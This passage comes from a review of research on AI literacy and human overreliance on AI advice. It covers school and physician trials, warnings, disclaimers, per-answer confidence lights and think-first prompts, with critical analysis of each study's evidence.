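2. Lessons give them the missing knowledge.
3. They use this knowledge when they decide whether to accept an answer.
4. Using it makes them accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A pupil may remember that chatbots invent references but be too rushed to check them, or may start to distrust every answer equally. An exam at the end of the course would detect neither problem.

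### Tests and self-ratings

Researchers measure AI literacy either by testing people or by asking them how much they know. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used tests in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They wrote 47 questions on where algorithms are used, how algorithms work, good practice and regulation, and cut them to 25 with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. The median score among 234 undergraduates was 18. For some of their other studies, they had two chatbots write a shorter test from a published list of 17 skills.

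In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) instead had people rate their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI on a 31-item questionnaire. Someone who overestimates their knowledge will look literate on such a questionnaire but not on a test.

Self-ratings can also be a poor guide to what people do. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave 116 French pupils a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI, their trust in it, and whether they knew ChatGPT's limits. Their answers had no relation to how well they then solved science problems with a chatbot (r = 0.01). This is an imperfect test of self-rated knowledge, because the questionnaire also measured other things and had not been validated for children of that age. But a school that surveyed its pupils after a lesson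 could easily misjudge what they had learned to do.

### Whether ignorance causes over-trust

In six studies of individuals and a comparison of 27 countries, Tully and colleagues found that people who know more about AI want to use it less. Most people expect the opposite. In one of the team's surveys, 64% of 301 people predicted that those who know more would want to use AI more, and all 36 executives the team asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

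In the study of undergraduates, participants took the test, saw a report written by ChatGPT, and rated how they would use such a program for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra right answer on the test went with a rating about 0.05 points lower, or about half a point for ten more right answers. The statistics from this study and three others imply small to moderate correlations, between about −0.07 and −0.32. The comparison of countries is weaker evidence because it measured literacy by job titles, courses and programming activity, which reflect a country's specialists more than its public.

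Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. Someone who does not know how a program can write a love poem may find it magical and feel awe, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. If this explanation is right, the pattern should depend on the task, and it did in an experiment with 1,006 people. Those who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, but less keen on it for other tasks.

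In an online study of 1,000 people, participants who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more willing to use it, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more than others did. Their willingness is weak support for the idea that ignorance causes over-trust, because people can want to use a system without overestimating it. A student who would hand in ChatGPT's essay unchanged, for example, may think it mediocre and not care. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that stressing the magic of AI may lead consumers to overestimate its abilities. That may be true of some customers, but the study found no sign that people who know less about AI generally think it more capable.

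Tully and colleagues also suggest that demystifying AI may make it less appealing. They did not test this by teaching anyone, so it is a guess. Based on their evidence, a good lesson might make people less interested in using AI but raise their opinion of its abilities.

Fernandes and colleagues studied overestimation directly, though they were mainly interested in how people judge themselves. They had 246 people in the United States work on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants solved 13.0 on average and thought they had solved 16.5. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores by more (r = 0.21). Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more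 overconfidence".

The word "brings" is stronger than the data support. A correlation of 0.21 means that self-rated technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation, and Fernandes and colleagues advise caution because the correlations are small. Self-rated critical appraisal and practical use were not significantly related to overestimation. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the problems, so those who thought the session had gone well might have concluded that they were good with AI. People inclined to think well of themselves would also give high numbers for both their knowledge and their score. Testing participants' knowledge before the problems would have avoided both difficulties.

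The same experiment also measured more directly how competent participants assumed ChatGPT to be. They guessed that it would have solved about 18 of the problems by itself, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Before starting, they had guessed between 16 and 17, so they became more optimistic while working with a system that, on its own, got nearly a third of these problems wrong. Their estimate of 16.5 for their joint effort was lower than the 18 they thought ChatGPT could get alone, so they may have overestimated their own performance largely because they overestimated ChatGPT's.

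A second experiment offered 452 people a bonus for accurately estimating their scores. Those with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems, and those without it by 3.9. The AI raised people's scores and their estimates by nearly the same amount.

Some evidence does link ignorance of AI to reliance on it. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites two such studies. In a 2021 study of treatment choices by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who said they were extremely familiar. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people who knew more about AI tended both to accept fewer of its mistakes and to reject less of its good advice. These are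 correlations too, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, such as education and occupation.

Ignorance cannot fully explain why people rely on faulty technology. Skitka's students underestimated how reliable their flight aid was, yet still followed most of its wrong instructions. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, some participants knew that AI could give them incorrect information and accepted the risk, so a lesson on AI's mistakes would have repeated what they already knew.

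### What there is to teach

Lessons about AI vary in how much they explain. Haritz and colleagues describe a review of 126 school activities on machine learning. In the most common type, a program learns from labelled examples. Almost 60% of the entries on this type only involved using a model, pressing buttons or putting a finished model to work, and pupils made something of their own in just two.

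Haritz and colleagues propose lessons that show pupils how AI works internally. In one example, pupils sort animal cards by the animals' features, draw the sorting rules as a tree on a whiteboard, and then write the rules as a program. At each stage they use a ready-made version, modify it, and then create their own. A class that did this would understand how a simple classifier works, and would probably see why it fails on an animal unlike any on the cards.

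Knowing more about AI's limits does not necessarily lead people to make better decisions. Haritz and colleagues base their argument on theories of learning rather than a trial. In research they cite, knowing more about AI tends to lower people's trust in a system whose workings they cannot see, but it also makes them appreciate how useful the system is, which increases their reliance on it.

Knowing that a system makes mistakes is also not enough to recognise one. A person who understands that a language model predicts likely text cannot work out from this which of its sentences about tax are false. Knowing that such models invent legal cases is more useful, because a lawyer then knows what to look up. To recognise most other errors, a user needs to know the subject. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* recommends that students acquire relevant knowledge before they work with AI, since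 otherwise they have no basis for judgement.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 90% of them regardless of whether they are right. The user accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects eight right ones. A lesson on AI's unreliability then makes the user more suspicious of every answer, and the share accepted falls to 70%. The user now accepts 14 wrong answers, four fewer than before, but rejects 24 right ones, 16 more than before. The lesson therefore helps only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

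In general, uniform suspicion pays only if

harm of accepting a wrong answer ÷ harm of rejecting a right one > p ÷ (1 − p),

where p is the share of answers that are right. At 95% accuracy the ratio has to exceed 19. Suspicion can still be sensible where mistakes are dangerous, but it becomes more expensive as AI improves.

Now suppose that half of the AI's 20 wrong answers contain an invented reference, and that the lesson teaches the user to look up references. The user catches all ten of those, accepts nine of the other ten wrong answers, and still rejects only eight right ones. This lesson halves the number of wrong answers the user accepts, and its only drawback is the time spent looking up references. It works because it gives the user a way to tell some wrong answers from right ones.

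### A text on ChatGPT's limits

Puppart and Aru tested a short lesson on pupils in their last year at Estonian secondary schools. They invited 72 schools, ten took part, and they analysed the results of 36 pupils. Nineteen of them, chosen at random, read a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, described its main risks and limitations with screenshots of its mistakes, and gave advice on using it well. The other 17 read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is and what it is good at. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

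The pupils then worked on eight mathematical puzzles meant for children about four years younger. They saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's real answer beside each one. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. The pupils said whether they would use ChatGPT's answer, and if not, they chose another from a list of four.

Across both groups, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The two groups compare like this:

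| | Read the text on limits | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers accepted** | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| **Gap between the two** | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

Pupils who had read about ChatGPT's limits rejected significantly more of its right answers. They also accepted somewhat fewer of its wrong ones, but this difference was not significant. If anything, they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

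These figures are very uncertain because they come from 36 pupils. The published averages and spreads imply that the text's true effect on the acceptance of wrong answers could plausibly range from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The title's statement that the lesson "does not reduce over-reliance" is therefore too strong. The researchers excluded five other pupils who had skimmed the text in under 30 seconds, which may have made the remaining readers slightly more conscientious than the comparison group.

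Puppart and Aru were puzzled that the text made pupils reject more right answers. They considered whether reading about flaws had put pupils off ChatGPT in general, but dismissed this because pupils would then have accepted fewer wrong answers too. The pupils in their sample did accept fewer wrong answers, though, and the uncertainty is wide enough to include a fall as large as the one for right answers. General suspicion, as in the invented example, therefore fits the data well enough.

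Thinking for longer did not obviously help either. Pupils who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong answers rejected more of them, but pupils who took longer over its right answers also rejected more of those. One reading is that the longer pupils thought, the more likely they were to reject an answer, right or wrong.

The pupils' results on the puzzles suggest why. Across the two groups, pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then picked the right one 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Most of them could not solve these puzzles, so they had little to go on except how ChatGPT's reasoning looked, and a better understanding of AI would not have taught them the mathematics they lacked.

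Before starting the puzzles, the pupils rated how much they had learned from their text. Those who read the long one felt better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limits. Puppart and Aru suggest that the pupils may already have known about these limits. If so, the text reminded them of the limits without teaching them anything new about them.

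A similarly brief lesson worked in a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, which Puppart and Aru mention. A five-minute text on AI literacy led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations and reject fewer right ones. That study used a simulated AI, and Puppart and Aru suspect that people trust real chatbots differently. The two results may also differ because the texts were different, or because one of the experiments was very small.

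### A two-hour school workshop

Clerc and colleagues ran a longer, two-hour workshop with some practice for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong or incomplete. They discussed faulty answers together, then worked in small groups on questions for a chatbot. For each question, they predicted whether the chatbot would answer it satisfactorily, tried it, judged the answer and revised the question if necessary.

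Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to type in. Half of these questions contained all the necessary details, while the others left out something important and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. Nobody told the pupils that some of the questions were incomplete.

| | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
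|---|---|---|
| **Used the suggested question when it was complete** | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| **Used it when it was incomplete** | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| **Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question** | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| **Average final score out of 20** | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, distinguishing more sharply between its answers to complete and incomplete questions. The opposite happened in Estonia. The workshop made pupils more demanding mainly when a question was incomplete, and hardly changed what they did with complete ones.

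When pupils without the training replaced a complete question with one of their own, their marks were about four points lower than when they used the original. The workshop pupils' marks did not drop in this way, presumably because they had learned what a question needs to contain. Telling pupils to be more critical without teaching them this could have done harm.

The evidence is weaker because the researchers could not assign pupils to groups at random. The timetable determined which whole classes went to the workshop, leaving 76 pupils in one group and 40 in the other. The workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with, and the analysis treats pupils as independent although they shared classmates and teachers. Attendance may also have mattered. Another 27 pupils went to the workshop but missed the test, so the workshop group included only pupils who turned up twice at the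 end of the school year, while the others had to turn up only once. Pupils who turn up both times are probably a little more diligent on average. These differences between the groups could easily have produced the gap in final scores, which was only 1.1 points. They could less easily have doubled the rate of follow-up questions.

Adults had also just told the workshop pupils to question a chatbot's answers. Some may have done so two days later because they knew it was expected. Clerc and colleagues do not know how long the habit lasted or whether it spread to other subjects.

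The two school experiments also dealt with different kinds of error. Most of the bad answers in France were bad because the question had been incomplete. A follow-up question works well for that problem but poorly for a fluently written false answer. When Steven Schwartz followed up with ChatGPT about the missing case in *Mata v. Avianca*, it replied that the case was real. Clerc and colleagues did not try to teach pupils to check facts against other sources, so their workshop may have made pupils good at getting fuller answers but no better at noticing false ones.

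### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Physicians in a trial in Pakistan knew their subject and had received far more teaching about AI than any of these pupils. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

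Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use the usual medical resources and consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations. A random half got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

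Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The results were:

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| **First-choice diagnosis correct** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

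The difference in the main score was clearly more than chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7 points. It is an average over all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the errors did not harm the physicians' work on those three cases, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Some participants did not consult ChatGPT at all, so the loss must have been greater among those who read the faulty advice.

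Every participant in this trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training were still vulnerable to wrong advice, but it cannot show whether the training helped. The course halved the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points on average, made no difference if they would have lost 14, and did harm if they would have lost seven. To find out, the researchers would have needed some untrained physicians in both groups. They aimed instead to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias among physicians, according to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

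In response to this same trial, Zwaan and colleagues objected that bad advice misleads people no matter who gives it. If the physicians would have followed a mistaken colleague just as readily, lessons about language models may help them less than practice in weighing any second opinion.

The trial also did not include physicians who worked without AI, so it does not show that faulty recommendations left anyone worse off than having none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a companion trial that did include such a group. In that trial, 58 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had also received training, worked on up to six cases in 75 minutes. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, and those without one scored 42.6%. If the cases in the two trials were about equally hard, which is far from certain, even physicians whose AI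 was wrong half the time did much better than they would have done without it.

According to the companion trial's abstract, the result underscores a "critical need for AI education". However, the trial compared trained physicians with and without a language model and had no comparison group without the training. It therefore supports giving trained physicians a good model but does not show whether the training contributed. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it, so even after training they were evidently not getting its full benefit, perhaps because they rejected some of its good suggestions.

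Researchers commonly train everyone in such studies. The medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) had a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before they used a chatbot, and a follow-up trial of a nudge, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again recruited physicians with AI training. This is reasonable, since a hospital would not want untrained staff to use an unfamiliar tool. But it leaves no untrained group for comparison, so there is little evidence so far on whether the courses work in medicine, where they are long and mistakes can do serious harm.

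### Lessons for pilots and students

About 25 years ago, aviation psychologists compared people with and without training about automation's errors, using older kinds of automation. In Skitka and Mosier's experiment, students did a simulated flight task alone or in pairs, and some were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes. Those students followed fewer of the computer's wrong instructions than the others did, but they were no better at noticing events that the computer failed to report.

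One plausible reason is that people need a cue to recall what they were taught. An instruction on the screen can remind a student that instructions can be wrong. When the computer misses an event, nothing appears on the screen to remind a student who is busy steering of the lesson. The same would apply when a language model's answer is accurate but leaves out an important exception. A user who has learned to doubt a chatbot's statements has to make a separate effort to consider what is missing from them.

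In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then gave professional aircrews explicit training on automation bias. This time the training made no detectable difference, and neither did on-screen reminders to verify the computer's information. The best predictors of crews' performance were how they had done on an ordinary flight beforehand and how important the event was.

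Professional pilots may have had less to gain from the lesson than students, because they already knew about checking instruments. An experiment with a limited number of crews can also miss a moderate effect, so the result doesn't show that training can never help pilots. But it does suggest that explaining the problem to people may not be enough to make them avoid it, even when they understand it and their lives would depend on avoiding it.

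### Literacy as a legal duty

As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required companies that supply AI systems, and organisations that use them, to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They had to take account of people's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they would use the system. The duty began to apply in February 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed removing the duty from companies and having the Commission and the member states encourage them to train their staff instead.

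Neither wording specifies what level is sufficient or how to measure it. The Act's definition, which Haritz and colleagues quote, covers "skills, knowledge and understanding" for using AI in an informed way, as well as awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Awareness is the easiest of these to provide, and an employer can document it with an attendance list from a talk. It also has the least support from the experiments, since the software engineering students had this awareness and relied on AI anyway.

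An employer could test fairly cheaply whether training works. Two similar groups of staff would judge a mixture of right and wrong outputs from the system they use at work, on the tasks they normally do. One group would then take the course while the other waited, and both would judge a fresh mixture some weeks later. The employer would need to count both the wrong outputs that people accepted and the right ones that they rejected, because a course that only made people suspicious would look successful if the employer counted only the wrong outputs accepted.

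## Warnings, practice with errors and prompts at the moment of decision

An employee who hears a talk about AI's mistakes in January may not encounter a serious one until March. Designers and employers can also intervene closer to the decision. They can warn people about a particular error, let them see the system fail, attach a signal to each answer, or make them think before they see the answer.

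These measures address different causes of assumed competence. A warning counters the expectation that a machine is accurate because it is a machine. If it names the tasks on which the system fails, it also counters the habit of generalising from one success to other tasks. Practice with failures counters the carelessness people learn from a long run of correct output. A signal beside each answer gives readers a better basis for judgement than fluency. Making people think first counters the wish to save effort, so it could help even people with no mistaken beliefs about the machine.

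### Warnings before a task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, ran three experiments with an invented disease. Participants diagnosed it by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all with a 60 to 40 split in favour of the same colour. The researchers then told participants that the AI was turned off and had them judge 25 more samples alone, to see whether they would repeat its mistake.

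In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can make biased or wrong recommendations. On the type of sample that the AI always got wrong, people gave the wrong answer this often:

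| | With AI, warned | With AI, not warned | Alone later, warned | Alone later, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment ("20% wrong")** | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| **Second (general warning)** | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| **Third (general warning)** | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The warnings hardly changed how often people followed correct advice. On the hardest type of sample that the AI got right, warned people rejected its advice 5% to 7% of the time and unwarned people 3% to 6%. In the first two experiments, the warning therefore helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, whereas the text that Estonian pupils read about ChatGPT mainly made them reject correct answers. This is probably because the tasks differed. Anyone who looked carefully at the cells could see the answer, and people who worked without AI in the third experiment misjudged only 4% of the samples on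 which it would have misled them. Most of the Estonian pupils could not solve their puzzles, so they had no reliable answer of their own when they doubted ChatGPT's.

The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but this time it gave almost no protection while the AI was on. One possible reason is that people did not take the warning in. In the experiment with a harmful sham AI, a negative description changed how accurate people expected to be only when they had to show that they had understood it. The advice to state an error rate instead of an accuracy rate is also less well supported than it looks. Students who read "80% correct" followed 20% of the wrong recommendations and those who read "20% wrong" followed 13%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

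In all three experiments, warned people made the AI's mistake less often than unwarned people when they later decided without its help, so some protection probably carried over, though its size is uncertain. The difference was not significant in the first and third experiments. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning worked in the third because unwarned people differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while warned people did not. But this does not show that warned and unwarned people differed from each other. In the first two experiments, the warning also made no significant difference to how people judged new samples that were half dark and half light, which they could only guess at.

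Participants seem to have had a fair idea of how often the AI was wrong. In the third experiment, those who had noticed errors put the rate at about 20%, whether or not they had been warned, when it was 17%. In the first, the students who had received no figure gave the most accurate estimate but followed the most wrong advice. Participants made these estimates at the end, so they may have worked out the rate too late to use it. Even if they had known the rate earlier, they would not have known from it which samples to check.

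### Disclaimers that never change

Many chatbots permanently display a notice that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to unreliable AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In a study by Spearing and colleagues (2025), a warning about AI as a source of information lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims that an AI had written.

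Bo and colleagues (2025) compared three measures to reduce overreliance on AI among 400 people, who solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. One was a permanent disclaimer, another highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and the third gave advice but left people to work out the answer themselves. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions. But they generally did not help people rely on the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong, and some people became more confident after relying on it inappropriately.

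A permanent notice appears beside both right and wrong answers, so, like a language model's fluency, it cannot help anyone tell them apart. Blanchard and colleagues point out that it may also compete with the company's own advertising. A firm that promotes its chatbot as reliable encourages customers to treat the answers as already checked.

More specific information has worked better. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found that telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately across three kinds of task. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong ones. Links make answers easier to check, but explanations can make them seem complete without helping people check them. However, someone has to find a system's weak spots before describing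 them, and this is difficult when a small change in a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Practice with an aid that fails

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied 24 people who supervised a simulated life support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and the researchers recorded how thoroughly people checked its diagnoses against the system's readings before acting. The researchers exposed some trainees to rare failures of the aid. These trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though not always completely. People who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked little, so practice with failures should reduce such mistakes, but the researchers did not expect it to eliminate them.

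Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey again trained 24 people in a companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Some practised with an aid that sometimes failed to report a fault, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced the missed alarms watched more closely for unreported faults and overlooked fewer of them, so they made fewer errors of omission. However, they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and they made just as many errors of commission by following wrong ones.

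Skitka and Mosier's lesson on automation bias had the opposite effect: their students followed fewer wrong instructions but still overlooked problems the computer failed to report. Practice may have helped with those problems because it taught trainees to look at the gauges without being prompted. But although the trainees learned that the alarm was unreliable, they did not conclude that the diagnoses might be too. People similarly followed a robot through smoke after it had guided them badly to a meeting room. A chatbot course that shows people invented references may likewise do little to help them spot a missing exception or a wrong sum.

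Both experiments were small, and Manzey's later review with Parasuraman, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They cannot eliminate it, but the trainees who had experienced missed alarms did make fewer errors of one kind. Extra checking is also better than general suspicion in one way, because an operator who checks a correct diagnosis can still accept it and loses only a little time.

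### A traffic light beside each answer

A signal that changes from one answer to the next can show people which answers to check. Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted in June 2026. Their earlier trial had shown that planted errors misled physicians with AI training. In the new trial, they gave six written cases to 72 physicians with AI training, who could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

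The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see either the recommendations alone or the recommendations with two cues. One cue showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other rated each recommendation with a percentage and a coloured light. According to the trial's registry entry, the system averaged confidence scores for the recommendation from three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between.

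Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or quite large. Because the two cues came together, the trial did not measure their separate effects. A reminder of ChatGPT's average accuracy resembles a general warning, so the light may well account for most of the benefit.

The score averages all six cases, so it does not show separately how physicians used correct and wrong recommendations. If the cues made no difference on the three cases with correct recommendations, they raised scores on the three with wrong ones by about 15 points. They could also have raised scores by 20 points when the recommendation was wrong and lowered them by five when it was correct, which would give nearly the same average. Those changes would raise the average score when half the recommendations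 are wrong, but lower it by almost four points if only 5% were wrong.

### When the rating is wrong

A light can be green beside a wrong answer or red beside a right one. The physicians' trial probably favoured the lights because the researchers had planted the errors. GPT-5.1, one of the three models that rated the advice, is likely to be better at detecting a mistake somebody has inserted than one it has made itself. A model that favours a wrong diagnosis will tend to assign it high confidence. Other models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, so using three of them may add less than it seems to.

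Averaging can also hide a disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and two models report 100% confidence in a recommendation while the third reports only 45%. The average is about 82%, so the light is orange, although by the third model's estimate the recommendation is more likely wrong than right.

The main danger is that people relax when there is no red light. Suppose physicians without a light catch half of an AI's errors. With one, they catch 70% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the others. If s is the share of errors that the light marks red, they catch

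0.7 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

of all errors. A light that marks 80% of the errors raises the share they catch from 50% to 58%, but one that marks 40% lowers it to 34%. With these invented numbers, the light has to mark at least two-thirds of the errors to do any good. False alarms matter too, since physicians who often see red beside sound advice will either reject it or learn to ignore the light.

Qazi and colleagues planned to compare the effect of the cues across the colours, which would show part of this. The closest evidence so far is the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, where radiologists followed many wrong suggestions from a system whose first ten had been right. Those suggestions were diagnostic categories, and a rating of somebody else's advice may have less influence. But people could well come to trust a light in the same way after it has been right many times.

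### Answering before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for one with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended replacements, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

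Some participants saw the recommendation and an explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two of the designs. The researchers first analysed the three steps together, then compared them with each other and found no significant differences. For the choice of which ingredient to remove, the results were:

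| | No AI | Advice at once | Think-first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right choice when the AI was right** | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| **Right choice when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Accepted the AI's wrong choice** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **Right choice on all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The first row follows from the other averages, because the AI was wrong on three of every 12 meals. Making people think first lowered their acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and their acceptance of right advice by about five. They became better at telling the two apart, but their overall accuracy hardly changed because right advice was three times as common. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that the steps reduced reliance on both right and wrong predictions. When the AI was wrong, people who had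 to think first still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Some of the people who saw the advice immediately also saw a statement of the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. They did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. A confidence figure may need to be more noticeable than a line of text, or people may need a reason to act on it.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that think-first steps mainly help people who enjoy mental effort. In this group, acceptance of the AI's wrong choice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But when the AI was wrong, the share who identified the right ingredient to replace rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the first and from 9% to 26% in the second. The warning is based mostly on a stricter measure that also required choosing the best replacement,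 which few people in either group did.

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This could limit the use of such steps outside the laboratory. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate some inconvenience, but says consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even if the effort improves their decisions.

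Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which three such steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people's judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps helped least with people who did not enjoy thinking hard. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation, which left them to work out the rest, than with no explanation, and fewer still with a full one. A full explanation probably makes mistakes easy to see on tasks like these, so there is no benefit in making people work out part of it themselves.

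The effect of a prompt also depends on what it asks people to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI that wrote a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, and others did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Combining the two sets of questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so a company that relies on users' preferences could choose the less effective design.

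### Advice on request or after a disagreement

An AI can also hold back its advice until someone wants it or seems to need it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. Their AI, a real face-recognition model, was right on 92.5% of the pairs, which is closer to ordinary use than an AI that is wrong half the time.

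In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically on half the pairs and could ask for it on the other half, which they did only 27% of the time. They did slightly better with automatic advice when the AI was right and somewhat better with advice on request when it was wrong, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was about the same. People tended to follow advice they had asked for, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

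In another experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict, but on half the pairs they saw a score of how similar the faces were only if they asked for it. They asked on 12% of the pairs when the verdict was right and 20% when it was wrong, so their doubts were a slightly useful guide to its errors. After asking, they followed the verdict less often. This lowered their accuracy when the verdict was right and did not significantly raise their accuracy when it was wrong.

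In the last experiment, 86 people sometimes saw the AI's verdict alongside the photographs. At other times they answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. When advice came with every pair, people's answers matched 94% of the AI's correct verdicts and 28% of its wrong ones. When advice appeared only after a disagreement, people accepted 59% of the correct verdicts they saw and 16% of the wrong ones. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice and showing it selectively can reduce overreliance, but also makes people ignore more correct advice.

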